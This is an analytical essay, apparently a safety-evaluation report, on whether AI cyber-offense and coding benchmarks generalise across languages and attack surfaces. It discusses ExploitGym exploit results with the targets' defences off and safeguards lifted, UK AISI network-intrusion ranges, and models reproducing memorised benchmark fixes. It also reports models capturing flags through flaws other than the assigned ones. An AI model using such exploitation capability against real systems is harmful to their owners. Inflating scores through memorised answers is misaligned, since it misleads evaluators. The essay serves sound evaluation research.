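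Real suites are not random samples, so none of these percentages applies directly to ExploitBench or any other test. To sample randomly, an evaluator would need an agreed list of attack surfaces, and none exists. It is also unclear how to count surfaces, since V8 and SpiderMonkey could be two surfaces or two examples of one.

Builders also favour surfaces that a program can score, so they may never select one like a help desk that answers the phone. If both dangerous surfaces are excluded this way, the evaluator will always miss them, however many other surfaces the suite includes.

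Choosing a surface deliberately can also work better than choosing one at random. An expert who correctly expects models to be most dangerous on browser engines will find the danger by testing that one surface, while a random draw would probably miss it. The 80% could therefore be too high or too low for a real suite with one platform. But attackers also choose deliberately, and someone who fails with V8 can try another target. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, which is especially hard when anyone can download the model.

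### Averages and the attacker's choice

Messick's structural aspect covers how to combine results from several surfaces. Suppose that any score above 70 on a surface in the invented table is enough to do serious damage there. Model B is then dangerous because it scores 90 on web applications. A criminal could use it to attack a web shop, and its score of 20 on browser engines would do nothing to protect the shop. An evaluator could see this danger from the highest score but would miss it by averaging. The means are 50 for Model A and 40 for Model B, both below 70, so an evaluator who averaged would pass both models and consider Model A the more worrying.

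A mean would suit a different decision, such as which model a company should buy to look for flaws in many kinds of software. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to fit the scoring method to the decision the test will inform.

The maximum has its own faults. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of ten surfaces and gets one try at each, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which would make its highest score 100%. That success is real, but the score greatly exaggerates the model's reliability. The scores are also comparable only if the tasks are equally hard, as they are in the invented table. In practice, 90% on easy web tasks may show less skill than 60% on hard kernel tasks.

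*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, avoids a similar problem by keeping its measures separate. It compares models on what they know, how well they resist misuse and how harmful their answers are, each in its own units. A cyber evaluator could likewise report a result for each surface, with its own danger threshold. Messick mentioned using several cut scores instead of a single total for the algebra placement test. A student may need to pass all of them, while an attacker who can choose where to break in may need to pass only one.

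Once inside, though, the attacker may need several skills together. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistent operation. It therefore has three tests, one for each skill, and a model must pass all three before OpenAI will consider it "High" in cyber capability, the level below Critical. Earlier models missed at least one threshold, and OpenAI used this and other evidence to judge them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three.

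Requiring all three skills makes sense if severe attacks need all three, but it makes narrow tests riskier. CVE-Bench, the consistency test, contains only web applications. A model that was erratic against web applications but dependable against kernels could miss the consistency threshold, and strong results on the other two tests would not make up for it. Evaluators could still require all three skills while testing each one on more than one kind of target.

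OpenAI's test for end-to-end attacks mixes the two ways of scoring. A model passes a scenario if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds, and its overall score is the percentage of scenarios passed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve of fifteen, or 80%. One of the three it failed required evading a network's defences. If it had passed that scenario and failed an easier one instead, it would still have scored 80%, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company with a defended network. OpenAI publishes the result for each scenario, so readers can see which ones a model failed.

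Messick warned that "low scores should not occur because the assessment is missing something relevant" to the construct. He was concerned about test takers, such as an applicant who loses a job because the examiners left out what she does best. She has reason to complain, and her complaint may lead someone to re-examine the test. A score of 20 on browser engines does Model B no harm, and its developer may be able to release it with fewer safeguards. The mistake instead harms the customers of a web shop, who did not take the test and have probably never heard of it.

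## Do results in one programming language carry over to others?

Researchers have given the same models coding tasks in many programming languages, and the results provide a fairly direct check on these predictions. For a long time, however, the best-known coding benchmark covered only Python.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report problems with it. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, along with the project's code from before the repair. The model has to fix the problem, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others confirm that the rest of the program still works.

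Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were too vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this was partly safety work. The company's framework for dangerous capabilities included model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" risk level in that category.

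The score soon became standard in model announcements, and people read it as a measure of software engineering ability. In Messick's terms, the test underrepresented that construct, because it covered only 500 fixes to 12 Python projects, while software engineering also includes work in other languages, larger changes and the design of new systems.

### The gap in 2025

*Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to eight languages and 2,132 tasks. The 500 Python tasks were those of SWE-bench Verified. The other 1,632, in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, remained after 68 annotators checked 2,456 candidates by hand. The annotators also estimated how long a person would need for each fix, from under 15 minutes to more than four hours.

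Zan and colleagues tested nine models with three agent frameworks (software that lets a model open files and run commands). Their conference poster describes the Python results as solid, but the best agent solved only about 12% of the Rust tasks. They concluded that even the best models "collapse beyond Python".

Kabir Khandpur (2025) built a smaller set, *SWE-bench Multilingual*, with the SWE-bench team. It has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python. He used a survey of programmers to choose popular languages, then looked for well-known projects with many reported issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, solved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Its results varied widely by language.

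| Language | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58% |
| Java | 43 | 53% |
| PHP | 43 | 49% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 35% |
| Go | 42 | 31% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 29% |

Rust has the highest score here, at 58%, but it was one of the worst languages in Multi-SWE-bench, at about 12% at most. Both teams tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the SWE-agent framework or a version of it, so a general weakness in Rust can't explain the gap. The Rust tasks themselves must have differed a great deal.

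The main problem with comparing languages on these benchmarks is that the tasks differ. A Rust task and a Python task come from different projects and involve different bugs, so a lower score in Rust may mean only that the builders found harder bugs there. Khandpur pointed this out. He had no human ratings of difficulty, so he used the number of lines in the original fix as a rough substitute, and found no obvious relation between fix length and success rate. The Rust fixes were longer on average, even though the model did best in Rust.

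Differences between projects in the same language can be as large as differences between languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all five tasks from Nushell, a command-line program in Rust, but only two of seven from Ruff, a Rust tool that checks Python code. In Go, it solved two of 14 tasks from one project and three of five from another. Project differences matter even more in Multi-SWE-bench, where Zan and colleagues took 397 of the 428 Go tasks from a single project, so the Go score largely reflects performance on that project.

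### The gap in 2026

By June 2026, the difference had almost disappeared for the strongest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives averages over five trials on both sets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 63% | 43% | 20 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 95.5% | 92.2% | 3.3 points |

If we treat each set as a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% interval for the 2026 gap is roughly zero to seven points. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 96.6% on Multilingual, according to the tracker LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. So leading models that score well on short fixes in Python now tend to score well on short fixes in other common languages too. Either growing general ability or heavier training on the other languages could explain this.

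The result does not extend to every model. Scores for the 15 models on the same tracker range from 30.8% to 96.6%. LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench* listed a best score of 52.7% on Multi-SWE-bench in May 2026, but it covered only six models, and the top three were all from MiniMax, a Chinese company.

Two scores near 100% also have to be close together. A model could be much worse at large, difficult changes in Go than in Python, and a test made up of short fixes would barely show it. The median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual changes ten lines. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant whose fixes are larger and spread over several files. That is about 15 points below its score on Verified, a much larger drop than the one from Python to the nine other languages.

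Anthropic has also moved on to harder tests. The main results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* leaves out every version of SWE-bench but includes other coding tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0, on which the model scores 49.1%. A score at that level leaves plenty of room for differences between languages to appear, if the test includes enough tasks in each.

### Twelve tasks in C++

SWE-bench Multilingual has too few tasks in each language. It has 42 to 44 tasks for most languages, but 30 for C and only 12 for C++, according to SWE-bench's official count. A security evaluator would particularly want to know about C and C++ because they are behind most of the memory errors in exploit tests.

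Suppose a model solves nine of the 12 C++ tasks, or 75%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives the following limits for a success rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For nine out of 12, the interval runs from 47% to 91%, so the model might fail half of C++ tasks like these or fewer than one in ten. The true success rate could be as low as 76% even if the model passed all 12. If it failed all 12, the rate could still be 24%, so those failures would be a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous skill.

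The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent samples, but 11 of the 12 come from one library for formatting text. The C++ result is therefore very weak evidence of performance on a database or a browser engine.

A model can get a high total score and still do badly in one language. Mythos 5 scored 92.2%, so it failed about 23 of the 300 tasks in an average trial, and those could have included every C++ task. Fable 5.2 failed about ten, so it must have solved at least a couple of the C++ tasks, but it could have failed the rest. Failures this concentrated in one language are very unlikely, but an evaluator who cares about C++ should still ask for the C++ results. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives only one figure for all nine languages.

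Practical limits explain much of the shortage. Khandpur kept the set small so that other people could run it quickly. Each project also needs its own working environment, and he discarded about 30% of the projects he considered because he couldn't build them on his machine or they took too long to build or test. This is convenience sampling again, and it may exclude large, complicated programs more often than small, simple ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists several other sets that go beyond Python, including ones for Java and C#, and also attributes their limited size to the effort needed to build them.

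### Fixes that the models had already seen

The 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified are public and popular, so their repaired code is probably in the training data of most large models. A model may therefore reproduce a memorized fix instead of working one out, which makes the benchmark's Python scores hard to compare with scores from other tests. This is another fault in the benchmark, and an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

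OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports strong evidence that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions that they should not have known. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, repeated parts of the task's description and the exact fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

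GPT-5 asked the questions and could see the correct fix, so it could have given the answer away. OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaked answers, and staff then read the examples it published.

A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task without remembering it. But OpenAI found cases where memory seems to have helped. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and the model included it in its solution.

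The same audit found irrelevant difficulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and others checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. Still, about 82 tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the whole set. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated only 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

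OpenAI described these faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks in an average trial. If Anthropic used the same tests, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered close to impossible. Perhaps OpenAI was too pessimistic, or Mythos 5 is good at guessing what a badly written test requires, or it may have memorised some of the answers. Anthropic screens for memorised answers, but the 95.5% score is still hard to interpret.

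Memorization could distort the comparison between languages in both directions. If models have memorized more Python fixes, Python scores are too high and the true gap is smaller than it looks. But the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual are also public and have had more time to enter the training data of newer models, so part of the rise from 43% to 92.2% could come from memorization.

Khandpur's original results give little sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet benefited from seeing the issues in training. It solved 42% of the issues from 2021 or earlier, which it had the most opportunity to see, and 46% of those from 2024. We can't assume the same of a model released a year after the benchmark.

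OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. No model reproduced a complete fix from Pro word for word. Mythos 5 may therefore have scored lower on Pro because memorisation helped it less, because the tasks are harder, or both. We can't tell which from the two total scores.

### The same problems in rarer languages

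A better comparison keeps the problem the same and changes only the language. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) does this with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that previously accepted answers only in Python. Contest problems suit this comparison because they specify what a program should output, whatever language it is written in.

*Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages*, a developer's small test published on HackerNoon, gave models the same 100 recent problems in Python, Java, Rust and Elixir. Elixir has about 120,000 public projects on GitHub, compared with Python's 26.5 million. GPT-5 mini solved 93% of the problems in Python and 63% in Elixir, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 84% and 83%. The models' ranking reversed, as Messick's theory suggests it can, though the nine-point difference in Python is small enough that chance may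 account for some of it.

Esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, are much further from ordinary programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in five that have 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public projects than Python. Programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Brainfuck has only eight commands. In the paper's conference version, leading models that scored 85–95% on standard coding tests scored 0–11% in these languages.

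Those models could not work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six newer models that could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers to each problem. Each language had 80 problems, such as sorting a list of numbers. Models solve nearly all of these in Python or JavaScript, so when they fail in another language, the language is the main reason. The table gives the percentage solved.

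| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
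| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The six agents are within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but 88.4 points apart on average in the unfamiliar languages. Kimi K2.5 drops from fourth place to last. The same three agents take the top three places on both measures, so the Python scores partly predict the ranking, but they don't show how far apart the agents would be in the unfamiliar languages.

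The gap between Sonnet and Opus depends heavily on the language. They tie at 100% on Whitespace and at 80% on Befunge-98, so an evaluator who used only those languages would consider them equal. On Brainfuck, Opus solves 80% and Sonnet 15%. The problems are identical in every language, so differences in task difficulty can't explain this model-by-platform interaction.

Sharma and colleagues use languages like Brainfuck, which few people need for real software, as stand-ins for things a model will not have seen in public code, such as a company's internal programming language or private configuration files. An attacker's model could encounter such languages or files inside a victim's network. But the test problems are short, and a real internal language would probably have documentation and be more like an ordinary language, so performance may not drop by the same amount in practice.

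The strongest agents often succeeded by avoiding writing directly in the unfamiliar language. In one Brainfuck task, Opus first wrote a program by hand that failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed every test. When the researchers prohibited this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Python ability therefore carried over to Brainfuck mostly for agents that found a way to keep using Python.

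The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Written advice made almost no difference, and Sonnet still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. When they gave Sonnet a small library of Python helper code, without solutions to any of the problems, it solved 64, as many as Opus had without help. Haiku solved only seven with the same library. An evaluator who took Sonnet's original 15% as the limit of its ability in Brainfuck would have underestimated it by 65 percentage points, and an attacker could close that gap by giving the model a few files.

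## Do results on one attack surface carry over to others?

An evaluator can set the same contest problem in Python and in Brainfuck, but can't move a flaw from the Linux kernel into a web browser. So evaluators can't compare attack surfaces as directly as programming languages. The best alternative is to test the same models on many real flaws from each surface, under the same rules, and check whether the models that do well on one surface also do well on the others.

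In May 2026, Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected 898 flaws that developers had already repaired for *ExploitGym*: 520 in ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. (A later version of the benchmark has 869.) The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to build an exploit. The target machine holds a secret string called a flag, which the model can read only by running unauthorized code.

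In the main experiment, the researchers switched off the targets' standard defences, and the AI companies lifted the filters that normally block hacking requests. The table gives the number of flaws each model exploited.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
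| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The top three models exploited nearly the same percentage of flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview exploited 20.6% of the flaws in ordinary programs and 20.5% of those in V8, GPT-5.5 exploited 13.7% and 14.6%, and GPT-5.4 exploited 7.3% and 8.1%. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The models did exploit fewer flaws there, but the benchmark contains almost three times as many flaws in ordinary programs. An evaluator who had tested these three models only on V8 could have predicted their results on 161 other software projects to within about a percentage point, so a narrow suite would have been good enough for this pair of surfaces.

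The same evaluator would have been badly wrong about the kernel. Mythos Preview's success rate drops to 6.2% on the kernel and GPT-5.5's to 11.4%, so the top two models swap places, while GPT-5.4's falls to 0.5%. No single discount would have corrected the V8 scores for all three models, because the success rate on V8 was about 3 times the kernel rate for Mythos Preview, 1.3 times for GPT-5.5, and about 16 times for GPT-5.4.

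GPT-5.5 exploited ten more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview. If the two were equally good at kernel exploits, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time (treating the results as independent), so GPT-5.5's lead may be due to chance. The evidence that their relative performance changes between surfaces is stronger. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 1.6 times GPT-5.5's on ordinary programs but about half of GPT-5.5's on the kernel. A shift that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times, although anyone who searches a table for the most striking reversal should expect to find a few flukes.

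The order in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rank depends on whether the target is a browser engine or a kernel. In the caption of their ExploitBench chart for Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that a higher success rate "indicates greater cyber capability". That reading would be safe if models ranked in the same order on every attack surface.

### Other explanations for the kernel result

The researchers tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differently from the other models. They ran those tests in collaboration with Anthropic, and Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The check on these two models' exploits was also more lenient. An exploit counted only if it used the flaw named in the task. For most models, two AI judges decided whether it did, and people settled disagreements, but for these two a Claude agent judged alone. In an audit, that agent wrongly accepted two of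 28 exploits that had used some other flaw. At that rate, perhaps five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted.

These differences could have inflated Mythos Preview's total, but they don't easily explain the reversal. To do so, the extra instructions would have to help with ordinary programs and V8 but help little with the kernel.

The time limit is a more plausible explanation. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. If kernel exploits take longer and one model works more slowly on them, the limit could change the models' ranking. The researchers later gave two models six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

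Some of the low scores have little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after classifying a flaw as impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and exploited fewer than half as many flaws despite being the newer model. Stopping may sometimes have been correct, since some tasks have no known working exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

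Each model also had only one attempt at each flaw. The best model exploited 157 flaws under that limit, but the models between them exploited 239 across all the experiments, including the six-hour runs. Attackers can use more than one model, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview failed on in the two-hour test, despite its lower total.

### What changes when the defences are on

Real targets normally have defences running, so Wang and colleagues had the model retry every successful exploit with standard protections enabled. These included scrambling the locations of code and data in memory and, for V8, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do with corrupted memory. The table shows the successes without and with these protections.

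| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The other four models lost all their successes, and the total for all seven fell from 369 to 69. GPT-5.5 kept its lead on the kernel. On V8, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 38 to 17 and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3. A company that had tested both models only on undefended V8 would have thought GPT-5.5 nearly as dangerous to browser users as Mythos Preview, and would have been wrong about the version of V8 that people use.

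The fall probably exaggerates the effect of the defences. The researchers reran only the successes, and a model that succeeded once on a hard task may fail the next time by chance. Without a second run on undefended targets, we can't separate chance from the effect of the defences. But chance alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's fall from 15 to zero on V8. In the one such case the researchers describe in detail, the defences blocked steps that its exploit depended on.

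A test can therefore be too narrow in its conditions as well as its software. Even with defences on, the V8 tasks leave out most of the browser. The model attacks the engine as a separate program, so it doesn't have to get past the outer barriers that Chrome puts around a web page.

### Flags that didn't count

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but the researchers counted only 120 of them as successes. In the other 90 runs, the model took control of the program through a flaw other than the one in the task. Mythos Preview did this 69 times. Together, the seven models captured 206 of their 575 flags, or 36%, this way.

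Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched the program for another.

Messick asked for evidence about the processes behind a score because of cases like these. A model can get the same flag by exploiting the assigned flaw, discovering a new one or remembering a published flaw in an old version of the program. These take different abilities, but an evaluator can't distinguish them by counting flags. If many of the extra flags came from memory, a high count would partly reflect irrelevant easiness, whereas flags from discovery would show more skill than the task asked for.

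Wang and colleagues had AI judges read the full record of each successful run to check only whether the model had used the assigned flaw. The two judges agreed on 294 of the 313 runs they both scored. On 58 runs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, one judge matched the human label every time and the other matched it 56 times. The more accurate judge ran on GPT-5.5 and so was grading its own model's runs, but its agreement with the human labels makes this less of a concern. Someone would still have to read the remaining runs more closely to tell whether the model had discovered the flaw or remembered it.

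Which number to report depends on the claim. The researchers had good reasons to use the stricter count, since a defender judging how serious a particular flaw is needs a test of that flaw. A safety team that wants to know whether GPT-5.5 can take over a program it has no right to control should use the 210 flags, because the 120 counted successes would understate the danger by 43%. The choice also changes the gap between models, since Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% in counted successes but by only 8% in flags. The flag totals combine all three surfaces, so we can't tell from them whether the models' order by flags also reverses on the kernel.

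### Old flaws, new flaws and where they came from

Scores don't always carry over within a single surface either. On V8, models did better with flaws people had reported than with flaws an automatic fuzzer had found. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report more serious flaws, while many of the fuzzer's crashes are shallow or hard to exploit directly. A test built only from the convenient fuzzing reports would therefore make models look weaker on V8 than one built from human reports.

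The age of a flaw may affect results more than the attack surface does. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. MindFort, which sells security services, describes the original version as 20 V8 flaws. Lee and Brumley's set has 41, so OpenAI may have used only some of them.

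Memorization is one possible reason for the drop, as with the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. But the new tasks may also be harder, since the new version was introduced because the old one no longer separated the best models. Chrome's developers may also have made V8 harder to attack in the meantime. Whatever the reason, 39.0% is the more useful figure for someone who defends Chrome, because attackers need new flaws to reach people with updated browsers.

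### Three surfaces with a lot in common

ExploitGym covers more attack surfaces than earlier security benchmarks, but its three surfaces (ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel) are similar. Most of its tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks that draws on Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Every flaw taken from CyberGym is a memory error in a C or C++ project. The V8 and kernel tasks also largely involve low-level memory errors.

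Ordinary programs and V8 test rather similar skills, so the close match between their results is weak evidence about results on a web shop that fails to check who has logged in. The kernel result is more troubling for a narrow suite because the order changed even among surfaces that share so much.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out Windows, iOS and Android, along with the applications that run on them. Most of the world's phones and office computers use these systems. Windows and iOS are mostly closed-source, so this sort of task would be much harder to build for them than for open-source software.

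The paper also compares ExploitGym with eleven earlier security benchmarks. Two consist of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into a small, deliberately vulnerable program. It classes the other nine as "userspace", meaning software that runs outside the kernel. None of the eleven covers a browser engine or a kernel.

The label "userspace" covers both CVE-Bench's 40 attacks on web applications and CyberGym's memory errors in C libraries, although the two have little in common for an attacker. A reader who sees that a suite covers userspace software well might assume that it includes both.

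### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The eleven benchmarks also cover a narrow range of tasks. Only four require an exploit, and those four contain 320 of the 4,678 tasks. The rest test whether a model can reproduce a flaw, repair it or write secure code. CyberGym, for example, tests only whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is an early stage of an attack.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at reproducing software flaws than at exploiting them. It reproduced flaws in CyberGym so well that Wang and colleagues used it to build part of ExploitGym. Some of the flaws they collected came without an input to trigger them, so they had Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked its work by hand. When they tested the same model on turning flaws into exploits, it succeeded with 15 of 898 flaws.

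Later Claude models differ in a similar way. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by far more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. A suite that tested only finding flaws would make the two models look more alike than they are. Covering more programs and operating systems would not fix this, because the suite would still leave out exploitation, which is part of the construct.

How much the omission matters depends on who will use the model. Someone who maintains a program mainly needs to find its flaws. A criminal who has found a flaw still needs a way to exploit it, and must write an exploit, buy one or get one from a more capable model.

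Evaluators have a widely used list of attacker activities but no agreed list of attack surfaces. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, grouped by purpose. The headings include scouting a target, getting in, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and taking data out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks would all fit under a few headings, mainly those for running unauthorized code and gaining higher privileges. Evaluators can use the catalogue to find activities that a test suite leaves out, but a suite that covers every heading may still have only one example of each.

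### From puzzles to whole networks

UK AISI used to rely heavily on public capture-the-flag challenges. It began building simulated networks as well because the challenges were unrealistic, not complex enough, and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also includes both formats, because separate challenges can't show whether a model can link the stages of an attack.

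UK AISI's puzzle results show that a test can rank models roughly correctly but misstate the gaps between them. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level challenges, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.4 solved almost three-quarters as many challenges as GPT-5.5, but in ExploitGym it exploited fewer than half as many flaws, and on the kernel it exploited one, compared with GPT-5.5's 22. The puzzle scores correctly placed GPT-5.4 third, but an evaluator could not have predicted from them how far behind it was on the kernel.

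The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network where Kimi K3 reached step 17, requires much more varied work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model must scout the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and copy data from a protected database. A human professional needs about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

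UK AISI concluded that the model was at least able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had gained access. This is a rule-in claim for a narrow target domain, and it is largely consistent with Messick's theory because almost every restriction in it matches a feature of the test.

A second network, Cooling Tower, gave a rough check on how far that result carried over. It simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The same version completed The Last Ones in six of ten. As expected, the model that did best on the corporate network was also the first to finish the industrial one. But ten attempts are too few to measure a difference between the networks. By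 the Wilson method, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60% on Cooling Tower and from 31% to 83% on The Last Ones.

The small numbers also leave the comparison with GPT-5.5 unsettled. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts according to gentic.news, but three times according to the later article. Neither count is statistically distinguishable from the original Mythos Preview's three.

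### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a way through it, a weakness to which Messick's warning about clues in simulations would apply. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a test on a network where no way through was deliberately left. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network that security experts have reviewed.

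The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. UK AISI then tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

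| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault interrupted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a 100% success rate, so only the time and cost show that the newer model is better. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

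In Zero Energy, UK AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Nobody had planted a route, so the models could not have succeeded by spotting one the designers intended. This makes Zero Energy much better evidence of open-ended attacking skill than The Last Ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate there at 76% or more by the same Wilson calculation. But Zero Energy is only one network, so the runs set no lower limit on the model's success rate against others. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate, so a real network could be easier or harder. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team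 of defenders watching for intruders, so the result is no evidence that the models can avoid detection or keep their access while someone tries to remove them.

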